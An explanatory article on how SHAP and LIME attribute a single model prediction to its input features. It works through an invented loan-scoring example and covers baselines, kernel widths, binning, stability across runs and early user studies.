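# Additive feature attribution: how SHAP and LIME explain a prediction as a sum of pushes

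## What an additive explanation of a prediction says

Additive feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Each method gives every input a positive or negative number. The sum of these numbers and a starting value equals the prediction or comes close to it. Two well-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), from 2016, and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), from 2017.

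A model here is a function that takes in facts about a case, called features, and returns a number. A loan applicant's features might include income and existing debt. The number may be a probability, a price or a score. People who have to act on a score usually set a threshold. For example, a lender might approve every applicant who reaches the threshold and refuse the rest.

Take an invented lender whose model has three features, each either 0 or 1. Income is 1 if it is high, job is 1 if the applicant has a steady one, and debt is 1 if it is high. The score is

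score = 40 + 10·income + 10·job − 20·debt + 20·income·job

and the lender approves at 60 or more. The last term adds points only for applicants who have both a high income and a steady job. It is an interaction, a part of the prediction that depends on two features jointly and on neither alone.

| Income | Job | Debt | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refused |
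| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | approved |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 30 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 30 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | approved |

All eight combinations are equally common among the applicants, so the average score is 360 divided by 8, or 45.

Ana has a low income, no steady job, and high debt, so her input to the model is (0, 0, 1). She scores 20, and the lender refuses her. The SHAP explanation starts from the average score, 45, and assigns −7.5 to income, −7.5 to job and −10 to debt. SHAP computes these values by averaging each feature's effect on the score over the orders in which the features could become known. Added to the average, they give Ana's score: 45 − 7.5 − 7.5 − 10 = 20.

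The 45 is the baseline, and the applicants whose scores were averaged to get it are the reference population. Each signed number is an attribution, or informally a push. The sum doesn't include the approval threshold of 60. Ana's score is 40 points below that threshold, but her attributions total −25 because they measure how far her score is from the average applicant's.

### One prediction and the whole model

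People have traditionally counted a model as interpretable if they could summarise its behaviour as a whole. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), a forerunner of the SHAP paper, gives the example of linear models, in which a single list of coefficients describes how the features relate to the output for every input. A forest of a thousand decision trees has no such summary. But the relation between features and output may still be simple enough to write down for a single input, and both LIME and SHAP rely on this.

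These explanations lack generality. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out that an explanation can match the model's behaviour around one case and fail elsewhere, and that features which matter across the population may not matter for the person whose prediction is being explained. Even in the small loan model, the attribution for a steady job depends on the applicant's income. Its SHAP value is +12.5 for an applicant with a high income and +7.5 for one with a low income, since only the first gets the extra 20 points.

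An explanation of one prediction can raise doubt about the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. But the explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words that have nothing to do with either subject. It took a count over the whole training set to confirm the problem. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

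*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes attribution from interpretability and explanation. It reserves "interpretability" for the extent to which a person can predict or audit a model from its structure. It treats "explanation" as the broad category, which also includes rules, examples and statements of what would have had to be different for the prediction to change. Attribution is the narrow task of splitting one prediction into a number per feature. The paper adds that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions that their users rarely state. Ana's −10 for debt describes the lender's formula and applicants, and is not evidence that debt makes people default.

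### The additive form

The general definition comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. They treat an explanation as a model in its own right, of the form

g(z′) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢ z′ᵢ, with i running from 1 to M.

Here g is the explanation model, a simple function that stands in for the original model f in one case. M is the number of features in the explanation, and z′ is a row of M switches, one for each feature. The switch z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present, meaning that its actual value is known, and 0 if it is absent or unknown. φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, a real number that can be positive or negative. φ₀ is the baseline, the value of g when every switch is 0. Σ means adding up the terms φᵢz′ᵢ for all M features.

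A feature's switch records whether the lender knows its value, which is easy to confuse with the value itself. Ana's income is 0 in the loan model because it is low, but its switch is 1 because the lender knows her income. The lender knows all three of her features, so every switch is 1 in her full explanation, and g(1, 1, 1) = 20. With every switch at 0, g(0, 0, 0) = 45, the expected score for an applicant the lender knows nothing about.

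Lundberg and Lee write x for the original case, x′ for its row of switches, and hₓ for the mapping that turns a row of switches back into something the model can read. (Sarpong and Commey use x′ for the baseline input instead.) The mapping is needed because most models cannot run with a feature missing. Someone has to choose a rule for what the model predicts when a switch is off, and that rule is the value function. Ana's SHAP figures come from filling in an unknown feature with values from the reference population. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues let a switch represent the presence of a word, even when the classifier's own input is far less readable. For images, a switch represents a patch of similar pixels, which they grey out when the switch is 0.

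Lundberg and Lee call an explanation locally accurate if g(x′) = f(x), meaning that the baseline and attributions sum exactly to the prediction. SHAP values have this property by construction. LIME gets its attributions by fitting a linear model to the complex model near the case being explained, so their sum with the baseline may only approximate the prediction.

Local accuracy requires g to match the model when every switch is on, but not at the settings in between. With only Ana's income switched on, g gives 45 − 7.5 = 37.5, whereas the average score of low-income applicants is 35. Three features have eight switch settings, and g has only four numbers to match them with, so it will miss some if the model contains an interaction.

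### The linear case

For a linear model one can write the attributions down directly. Let f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, where b is the intercept, the output when every feature is 0, and wᵢ is the weight of feature i. If the features are independent of one another, the SHAP attributions and baseline are

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]) and φ₀ = b + Σ wᵢE[xᵢ],

where E[xᵢ] is the average of feature i in the reference population. The baseline is then the average prediction. When one adds everything up the terms wᵢE[xᵢ] cancel, which leaves b + Σ wᵢxᵢ, the prediction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2013), in *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, use the same expression under an older name, situational importance: the difference between what a feature contributes at its actual value and what one would expect it to contribute.

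Without the interaction, the loan model is linear and equals 40 + 10·income + 10·job − 20·debt. Each feature averages one half. Ana's attributions are now 10 × (0 − ½) = −5 for income, −5 for job, and −20 × (1 − ½) = −10 for debt. The baseline is 40 + 5 + 5 − 10 = 40, and adding the attributions to it again gives 20.

High debt lowers any applicant's score by 20 points, but Ana's attribution for debt is −10. Half the applicants have high debt, so the average score already includes 10 points of the deduction, and Ana's attribution covers the other 10. An applicant without high debt gets an attribution of +10, even though the feature added nothing to their score. A reader who mistakes an attribution for a coefficient will be wrong by a factor of two here, and by other factors in other populations.

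Corollary 1 of Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP paper, which covers the linear case, misprints the baseline as φ₀ = b. With the paper's formula for the attributions, the sum then misses the prediction by Σ wᵢE[xᵢ]. This error is zero in the linear loan model because the weighted means cancel (5 + 5 − 10 = 0). Dropping debt as well leaves a score of 40 + 10·income + 10·job, which averages 50. Ana's score of 40 is then 50 − 5 − 5, but starting from b = 40 would give 30.

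The rest of the paper makes clear what Lundberg and Lee meant. Their first figure starts from E[f(z)], the expected prediction with no features known, and their local accuracy property fails if the corollary is read literally. They credit the linear result to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose own example would not reveal the slip either. Its model is 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1, so both means are zero and the intercept and the average prediction are both 4.

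### How the plots draw the sum

Most people see these numbers in a chart. The SHAP software package uses red for attributions that push the output up and blue for those that push it down, and it has two standard charts for a single prediction.

The documentation of SHAP's *waterfall plot* describes a chart that starts at the bottom with the expected output over the background data (the software's term for the reference population). Each row then moves the total by one attribution until it reaches the prediction. The software sorts the features by the size of their attributions, with the largest at the top. In Ana's chart, three blue bars would lower the total from 45 to 37.5 for income, to 30 for job, and to 20 for debt, which has the largest attribution.

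Readers may well mistake the running totals in a waterfall plot for predictions, but 37.5 is neither any applicant's score nor the average score of low-income applicants. The first figure in Lundberg and Lee's paper looks similar, but it adds the features in a single order, so each running total is the expected prediction given the features known so far. SHAP values average each feature's step over all orders, so the running totals in a waterfall plot don't have that meaning.

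The force plot lays the same numbers along one horizontal axis. Red bars come from the left and blue bars from the right, and they meet at the prediction. In one patient's force plot in *Comparative analysis of explainable machine learning prediction models for hospital mortality*, for example, features to the left of the output push towards death and those to the right push towards survival. Ana's plot would have one blue stretch, from 20 to 45. An applicant with the same debt but a high income and a steady job scores 60, with attributions of +12.5, +12.5 and −10. Here the red runs from 35 to 60 and the blue from 60 to 70, though the outer ends, 35 and 70, have no meaning of their own. The baseline of 45 falls inside the red.

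Both charts lose detail when there are many features. By default, the waterfall plot shows at most ten rows and merges the smallest attributions into one of them. The force plot omits the label of any feature whose attribution is less than 5% of the total of all attributions, ignoring signs. Neither chart changes the sum, but many small pushes can add up to a large one, and the viewer sees them only as one merged row or as unlabelled segments.

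The documentation gives an example in which one chart is not enough to understand a prediction. A model uses census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year in the 1990s. For one person, a capital gain of $2,174 pushes the prediction sharply down, although a capital gain might be expected to raise it. A second chart, which plots the attribution of capital gain for many people, shows that a small gain lowers the model's prediction more than having no gain does. The reason is unclear, and the documentation recommends examining the data more closely and training the model more carefully.

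### Scores, log-odds and probabilities

The loan score and its attributions are in points, but many models return less familiar quantities. For a classifier built with XGBoost, a widely used package for tree models, SHAP by default explains the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 50%, and negative log-odds correspond to lower probabilities.

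Attributions in log-odds sum to a total in log-odds, and there is no fixed rate for converting them to probabilities. A push of +1 raises the probability from 50% to 73% if the log-odds start at 0, but from 98.2% to 99.3% if they start at 4. Converting a feature's push into percentage points therefore requires knowing the total before that push is added. The baseline also depends on the scale used for averaging. If the reference population is two people with probabilities of 50% and 99%, their average probability is 74.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting the result to a probability gives about 91%.

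The force plot has an option that prints probabilities on the axis of a log-odds explanation. It changes only the tick labels, so bars of equal length cover unequal ranges of probability. Attributions sum to a probability only if the explanation is computed for the probability itself. *Leveraging explainable AI for gut microbiome-based colorectal cancer classification* has charts of such attributions, which start from an average of 0.53 and end at each patient's predicted probability of cancer.

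Log-odds suit models that add up evidence internally, and probabilities are easier to read, but neither is the one correct scale. Ribeiro and colleagues treat a classifier's output as a probability, while Sarpong and Commey treat it as the score before conversion to a probability. An explanation is incomplete without its scale, because the choice of scale can change which features appear to matter.

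Suppose the loan model's output is the decision itself, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Only applicants with a high income and a steady job reach the 60 needed for approval, whatever their debt, so the average output is 0.25. For Ana's output of 0, SHAP attributes −0.125 to income, −0.125 to job and 0 to debt. Debt had the largest attribution for the score but has none for the decision, although the lender, formula and applicant are the same. *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) calls the output being explained the quantity of interest, and its method requires whoever asks for the explanation to specify it.

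### Where the form came from

SHAP is based on a 1953 result by the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. He studied how the members of a coalition should divide what they have gained together, and showed that only one division satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Each member's share in that division is now called the Shapley value. Lipovetsky and Conklin applied the idea to linear regression in 2001. According to Lundberg and Lee, this method requires retraining the model on every subset of the features.

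Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, applied the Shapley value to single predictions of any classifier. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and checked whether the output changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested that idea on the expression "1 OR 1", which is true. Hiding either 1 leaves the result true, so both inputs get a contribution of zero and the result goes unexplained. They therefore considered every subset of features. If all four combinations of inputs are equally likely, "OR" is true three times in four, which leaves a gap of ¼ between the average and the actual result, and each input gets ⅛. They weighted all combinations of feature values equally, the same assumption that gives the loan model its average of 45. Their 2009 version had to retrain the classifier for each subset, but the 2010 method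 did not. Their later paper, published online in 2013 and in print in 2014, also covers regression models.

Datta and colleagues wanted reports that could accompany automated decisions, such as loan refusals, to support public accountability. They borrowed the Shapley value from work that had used it to measure influence in voting. LIME, published the same year, used no game theory.

In 2017, Lundberg and Lee noticed that six existing methods, including LIME and one by Datta and colleagues, produce explanations of the same additive form. They proved that, once we fix what the model predicts when features are missing, only the Shapley values satisfy local accuracy and two other conditions. LIME's usual settings do not produce those values, so SHAP and LIME can give different numbers for the same applicant.

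## How LIME fits a simple model around one case

LIME generates variations on the case being explained, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients are the attributions, and its intercept is the baseline. Because LIME needs only the model's outputs, the same procedure works for a neural network, a forest of decision trees or the lender's formula.

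### From a case to a regression

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation of a case x as the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

L measures how poorly g approximates the complex model f, πₓ gives more weight to errors at points close to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. The definition allows g to be a small decision tree or a list of rules, but the 2016 paper uses only linear models, which is why LIME's output has the additive form.

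LIME starts with a choice of on/off features, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. This choice limits what an explanation can show. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned images as "retro". The tone belongs to the whole image, so switching patches on and off cannot reveal its effect.

LIME then makes samples. For each one, it randomly picks how many of the case's features to keep, and which ones, and switches off the rest. It turns these on/off settings back into an input the model can process, such as a review with some words missing, and records the model's output.

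Each sample z gets the weight

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²),

where D is a distance and σ is the kernel width. A sample identical to the case has a weight of 1. At a distance of σ the weight is 0.37, and at 2σ it is 0.02. For text the paper uses cosine distance, which compares the mix of words in two documents, and for images it uses ordinary Euclidean distance.

Few people can take in hundreds of coefficients, so LIME keeps only K features. It selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that penalises the total size of the coefficients. Under a heavy penalty every coefficient is zero, and features enter the regression as the penalty eases, until there are K of them. LIME then discards the lasso's coefficients and fits new ones to the selected features by weighted least squares, which minimises

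Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))²

over all the samples, where z′ is the row of switches for sample z.

LIME's running time depends on the number of samples and the speed of the model. In 2016, using 5,000 samples to explain one prediction from a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, while explaining one from an image network took about ten minutes.

### Ana's refusal as a regression

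Suppose we switch off one of Ana's features by averaging the score over the population's values for that feature. Three features have only eight on/off patterns, so we can use all eight instead of sampling at random.

| Income | Job | Debt | Average score | Fitted value, equal weights | Weight if each "off" halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | off | 45 | 43.75 | 1/8 |
| on | off | off | 35 | 36.25 | 1/4 |
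| off | on | off | 35 | 36.25 | 1/4 |
| off | off | on | 35 | 33.75 | 1/4 |
| on | on | off | 30 | 28.75 | 1/2 |
| on | off | on | 25 | 26.25 | 1/2 |
| off | on | on | 25 | 26.25 | 1/2 |
| on | on | on | 20 | 18.75 | 1 |

If all eight patterns have equal weight, a feature's coefficient is the average score over the four patterns where it is on, minus the average over the four where it is off. For income this is 27.5 − 35 = −7.5. The coefficient for job is also −7.5, and for debt it is 26.25 − 36.25 = −10. The intercept is 43.75, so the explanation sums to 18.75, which is 1.25 below Ana's score of 20.

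The regression is off by 1.25 points on each of the eight patterns because of the interaction. Its three attributions equal Ana's SHAP values in this case because the loan model's only interaction involves just two features. The baselines differ, since SHAP fixes its baseline at the population average of 45.

A pattern's weight can instead halve for each switched-off feature, which corresponds to σ ≈ 1.2 if D² counts those features. Learning that Ana's income is low reduces the average score by 10 points when her job status is unknown, from 45 to 35, but by only 5 when it is known, from 35 to 30. Equal weights give the midpoint, −7.5. With the halving rule, the patterns in which her job status is known count twice as much, so the income coefficient becomes (−10 − 5 − 5)/3 = −6.67. The job status coefficient changes in the same way. Debt stays at −10 because its effect is the same in every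 pattern. The explanation now sums to 19.44.

As the kernel narrows, the coefficients for income and job approach −5, and the sum approaches 20. The weights therefore determine what the coefficients measure. With a narrow kernel, they show how the prediction would change if the lender forgot one fact about Ana and kept the others. A wider kernel also gives weight to cases where the lender knows almost nothing about her. One particular set of weights makes this regression return Shapley values for any model.

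The explanation also depends on K, the limit on the number of features. With K = 1, LIME would keep only debt, at −10, and the intercept would be 36.25. The explanation would sum to 26.25 and leave out income and job, which together could have earned Ana 40 points.

### Numeric features and their bins

An income can take thousands of values, so the LIME software has to turn it into a switch that is either on or off, just as a word is either in a document or not. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the default method. The software divides each numeric feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data, so each bin holds a quarter of the observations. The switch is on if a sample's value falls into the same bin as the value of the case. A line in the output therefore concerns a range, such as an income between 21,000 and 34,000, not the person's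 exact income.

To make a sample, the software picks one of the four bins at random for each feature, then draws a value from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the training data in that bin, cut off at the bin's edges. It samples each feature separately, so the samples can include a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience. The distance between a sample and the case depends only on how many features landed in a different bin, so a value just across the boundary counts as just as far away as one at the far end of the range.

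LIME fits the simple model with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients. Garreau and von Luxburg found that with the default 5,000 samples and a wide kernel, the result was indistinguishable from that of ordinary least squares.

They also worked out that, when the kernel is wide, a coefficient is the model's average output over samples in the same bin as the case, minus its average over samples in the other bins. If the bin is "income between 21,000 and 34,000", a coefficient of −8 means that the model's output averages 8 points less in that range than outside it, with all other features drawn at random. The coefficient does not measure the effect of earning a little more. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, points out that users can turn the binning off, and the coefficient then becomes a slope, the change in output per standard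 deviation of the feature.

For features that are categories, the software draws a replacement from the values in the training data. Ana's income has only two possible values, so a sample with the income switch off has a high income. The eight patterns are now the eight kinds of applicant in the lender's table. Low-income applicants average 35 points and high-income applicants 55, so with equal weights income gets −20. Job and debt also get −20 each, the intercept is 75, and the total is 15. When "off" meant unknown, Ana's attributions were −7.5, −7.5 and −10. Changing "off" to mean a different value makes them all −20, even though her case, the lender's formula and the type of regression are the same.

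### What the regression recovers

In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers whose workings they knew. They trained decision trees and logistic regressions on reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each prediction to at most ten words, and LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Garreau and von Luxburg later used mathematical analysis to study whether LIME also gives the right answer for models that are already simple enough for a person to explain.

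Much of what they proved is reassuring. As the number of samples grows, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values, for which they give explicit formulas. A feature that the model ignores gets a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each coefficient depends only on its own feature's function. The explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations, so a small change to the model changes the coefficients only slightly.

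Two cases whose values fall into the same bins get the same explanation, even if the model gives them different scores. The explanation cannot sum to the right score for both, so LIME does not satisfy local accuracy, no matter how many samples it draws.

The linear case shows what the bins do. If the model gives feature j the weight wⱼ, its coefficient in LIME is

wⱼ(mⱼ − m̄ⱼ),

where mⱼ is the average of the sampled values in the case's own bin, and m̄ⱼ is the average of the corresponding figures for the other bins. SHAP's formula for a linear model has the same shape, but it uses the case's actual value and the population average.

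If a feature is spread evenly between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1, dividing it into four bins gives bin averages of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. The coefficient is the average of the case's bin minus the average of the other bins. A case with the value 0.1 falls into the third bin and gets 2.5 − (−2.5/3) = 3.33. A case with the value −0.1 falls into the second bin and gets −3.33, although the model's outputs for the two cases differ by only 0.2. With five bins, both cases fall into the middle bin, and the coefficient is 0 because that bin averages 0 and so do the other four together. When Garreau and von Luxburg changed the number of bins from four to five in an experiment with ten such features, all ten coefficients dropped to nearly zero, even though the model was unchanged and still used every feature.

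### How near is near

How local a LIME explanation is depends on the kernel width, and the default is wide. Sources differ on its exact value. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75d) for d features, while *Green LIME* (2025) gives ¾√d. For ten features, these come to 2.7 and 2.4. In the kernel that Garreau and von Luxburg use, a sample that falls outside the case's bin on every feature still has a weight of 0.51 with the first width and 0.41 with the second, roughly half the weight of the case's closest neighbours.

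Changing the width can change the sign of a coefficient. Garreau and von Luxburg show this for a model trained on wine data, and a variant of the loan model shows why it happens. Suppose the lender replaces the 20-point bonus for having both a high income and a steady job with a 60-point deduction, and we again switch features off by averaging. Learning of Ana's low income then raises her average score by 10 points if her job status is unknown, but lowers it by 5 if it is known. Equal weights give income a coefficient of +2.5. If each switched-off feature halves the weight, the two effects cancel and the coefficient is 0. If each one quarters the weight, the coefficient is −2. All three explanations are correct results of the procedure, but someone who saw only one couldn't tell that other weights would give a different answer.

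Very narrow kernels have a different problem. Garreau and von Luxburg state that the coefficients fall to zero as the kernel width does. With ordinary least squares, the coefficients in Ana's original case instead tend towards −5, −5 and −10, and Garreau and von Luxburg's own formula for linear models doesn't contain the width. The shrinkage comes from the ridge penalty. When nearly all samples have weights close to zero, large coefficients do little to improve the fit, so the penalty keeps them small.

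In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had found that the width alone could remove a feature from the explanation of a linear model. They took the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, added eight features that have no effect on it, and ran a simplified version of LIME. With a width of 1, the two real features got coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, although they are equally important in the function. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient fell to zero. The later paper qualifies this result, because the simplified version measured distance from the values themselves and treated all the bins of a feature as having the same mean and spread. With the software's default method, no choice of width reduces a coefficient to zero when the model is linear, though the number of bins can.

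Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels, which avoid the region where coefficients shrink and change sign, and consider the default width satisfactory. But a wider kernel makes the explanation less local, and people use LIME for its locality. Sarpong and Commey regard the sampling distribution as part of the definition of a LIME explanation, because it determines which neighbourhood counts as local, and they ask researchers to report it. A chart of LIME's coefficients is incomplete without the kernel width, the bins and the sampling rule, because these choices can reverse the direction of a bar.

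### Different runs, different numbers

Because the samples are random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times per case on artificial data with eight features. A decision tree divided the data into six regions, and in each region three known features determined the label. The three features that LIME selected varied from run to run. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features used to divide the data, not the ones that determined the label there. When the researchers sampled at a tenth of the usual distance from one such case, LIME selected the right three.

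Their results on real data were mixed. For one newsgroup post about cryptography or electronics, LIME consistently picked the same sensible words, such as "crypto". For another post, it picked uninformative words. The researchers also trained a forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. LIME selected the same features for this forest in nearly every run.

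Measurements from 2026 suggest that LIME's top-ranked features stay fairly consistent between runs, and that the order changes mainly further down the list. Patel trained a forest of decision trees on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then used LIME to explain the predictions for 120 people five times each, with 5,000 samples per explanation. Between two runs, the median rank correlation of the twelve features was 0.944, where 1 means an identical order. The same three features typically had the largest attributions. The attribution for age typically changed by about 0.4% of the total size of all attributions.

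KernelSHAP, a sampling method for estimating SHAP values, reached a rank correlation of 0.997 in the same study. The comparison is slightly unfair because each KernelSHAP explanation combined 1,500 patterns with 40 reference people, which required about 60,000 inputs to the model, while LIME used 5,000.

In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) used the same sample parameter for SHAP and LIME. They took 50 cases from each of four datasets, explained each case 50 times, and measured how much the range of attributions for one feature overlapped with the range for another. A ranking is dependable down to the point where these ranges start to overlap too much. For a random forest, LIME's ranking was dependable at least as far down as SHAP's in 36% of cases in the heart disease dataset, 16% in the mobile phone dataset, and none in the other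 two.

Results for images are similar. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) describes ten runs of LIME on each of 100 images. The rankings of the ten most important patches had an average agreement of 0.889, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

An explanation can be repeatable without being accurate. Patel also measured how well LIME's linear model fitted the forest's outputs on the weighted samples. The median R², the share of variation that the linear model accounts for, was 0.545, so the explanation for a typical person misses a little under half of the variation in the forest's outputs around that person. More runs would not reduce this gap. R² was below 0.5 for a fifth of the explanations. Turning the default binning back on raised the median to about 0.62. The equal-weight regression for Ana, by comparison, has an R² of 0.97. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that LIME could show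 users an estimate of this fit alongside the explanation.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest way to reduce run-to-run variation is to draw more samples. In the linear case that Garreau and von Luxburg analysed first, the error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so halving the bound takes four times as many samples. Another option is to run LIME repeatedly and average the results, but *Green LIME* notes that this takes more computation. The paper instead uses the statistical theory of experimental design to choose LIME's sample inputs for the information they provide, rather than at random.

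Other proposals change the regression or the neighbourhood. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of the variants, describes methods that exclude samples far from the local neighbourhood. It also describes BayLIME, which uses Bayesian regression and can include prior beliefs about the coefficients to make them more stable. *ABLE* (2025) builds its local model from adversarial pairs, which use small changes to an input that flip the model's prediction. More realistic samples do not always make explanations more stable. In *Inpainting Insights*, a paper on photorealistic replacements for hidden patches, the two variants tested alongside standard LIME had lower agreement between runs than it did, at 0.852 and 0.723.

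When a linear surrogate fits poorly, a more flexible one is needed. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) presents HF-LIME, whose non-linear local model had significantly lower errors than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses decision trees trained like neural networks. These methods can represent interactions and give a more accurate explanation, but their output is harder to read than LIME's. A tree or a curve doesn't reduce to one push per feature, so the reader can't add up the pushes as in Ana's case.

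None of these repairs has settled how large a neighbourhood should be. Even if a method returns the same coefficients on every run, a different kernel width could change them. *Regional Explanations* (2026) still lists the kernel width among LIME's main difficulties, especially when there are many features, along with sampling that ignores the dependence between features.

### The 2016 tests with people

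Ribeiro and colleagues also tested whether LIME's explanations were useful to people. The participants were judging a model, and none was receiving a decision about themselves.

Two of the tests used the newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism, and recruited workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one, workers chose between a classifier trained on the original posts and a second trained on a version with many of the misleading words removed. The first was more accurate on held-out posts (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Each worker saw explanations of six posts, with six words per explanation, and 100 workers tested each way of producing and selecting the explanations. Most correctly chose the second classifier. LIME did best when an algorithm chose posts that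 together covered many important words, but most workers also chose correctly with a cruder method that removed the most influential words one at a time. The test therefore supports showing people the words more strongly than it supports LIME's way of finding them.

In the other newsgroup test, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words in the explanations for removal. In the first round, ten people each saw explanations of ten posts, with ten words per explanation. The researchers retrained the classifier without the words each person marked, then gave each of the ten new classifiers to five new people. They repeated this once more, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose over the rounds. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, and a chain of three people removed about 200 words when the algorithm chose the posts. The workers needed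 a sense of which words relate to religion, but no knowledge of machine learning.

In the best-known test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. It was supposed to tell wolves from huskies, but all the wolves in its 20 training photographs stood in snow and none of the huskies did, so it learned to detect snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. Of the 27 students, 10 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snowy patches. Now only 3 trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

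The researchers acknowledged that the sample was small. They also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs again without explanations, so some of the change may have come from the second look and from hearing the same questions again. The flaw was also one that a highlighted patch can show. A student who sees that a wolf prediction rests on snow can recognise the problem without attribution numbers or knowledge of the kernel width.

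## How SHAP divides a prediction among the features

SHAP starts from the same eight average scores as the LIME regression for Ana, but the user does not choose the weights. Ana's score differs from the average by 25 points, and the argument for SHAP is that only one way of dividing those points among the features meets a few general conditions.

### Six orders for three facts

Suppose the lender learns Ana's three facts one at a time and recalculates the expected score after each. The average of 45 includes 5 points from the income-and-job bonus, since a quarter of the applicants get those 20 points. Ana's low income and her lack of a steady job each rule out the bonus, so whichever the lender learns first removes all 5 points. Each fact also lowers the expected score by 5 points separately from the bonus. The first of the two therefore lowers the score by 10, and the second lowers it by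 5. Debt doesn't affect the bonus, so it lowers the expected score by 10 whenever the lender learns of it.

| Order in which the lender learns the facts | Income | Job | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, job, debt | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| income, debt, job | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| debt, income, job | −10 | −5 | −10 |
| job, income, debt | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| job, debt, income | −5 | −10 | −10 |
| debt, job, income | −5 | −10 | −10 |
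| Average | −7.5 | −7.5 | −10 |

Every row sums to −25 because its steps lead from 45 to 20. Each row could therefore serve as an additive explanation, but whether income or job lowers the prediction more depends on the row. Ana submitted all three facts on one form, so there is no reason to prefer one order over another, and SHAP averages the rows.

### The formula and its weights

Ten features have 3,628,800 orders, but many of these repeat the same step. In both orders that begin with income, for example, the income step leads from 45 to 35. The Shapley formula groups equal steps together:

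φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(M − |S| − 1)! / M!] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value function v(S) is the expected score when the lender knows only the features in S. The difference in round brackets is how much the expected score changes when the lender also learns feature i, which game theorists call the feature's marginal contribution. An exclamation mark means the product of all whole numbers from the given number down to 1, as in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1.

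The weight in square brackets is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i and (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of M! orders in total. For Ana's income the four terms are

⅓(35 − 45) + ⅙(30 − 35) + ⅙(25 − 35) + ⅓(20 − 25) = −7.5.

The lender knows nothing else about her in the first term, her job status in the second, her debt in the third, and both in the last.

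Wang, Wang and Inouye (2021), in *Shapley Explanation Networks*, write the weights in a form that is easier to remember. Each possible size of S gets the same total weight, 1/M, which the sets of that size share equally. With ten features, the empty set has a weight of 1/10, and each of the 126 sets of four features has a weight of 1/1,260. What a feature adds to the empty set therefore counts as much as the average of what it adds to the sets of four.

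Theorem 1 in the 2017 SHAP paper misprints the weights in the formula. It counts feature i among the known features but uses the weights for sets that exclude i, so the term for the full set contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. An earlier equation in the same paper, for a related method, gives the correct weights.

### Three properties

Lundberg and Lee justify this formula with three properties. One is local accuracy, which means that the baseline and the attributions sum to the prediction. Another is missingness, which means that a feature has an attribution of 0 if its switch is 0 in the original case, as with a word that doesn't occur in the text being explained. Missingness has no effect in Ana's case, because all her switches are 1.

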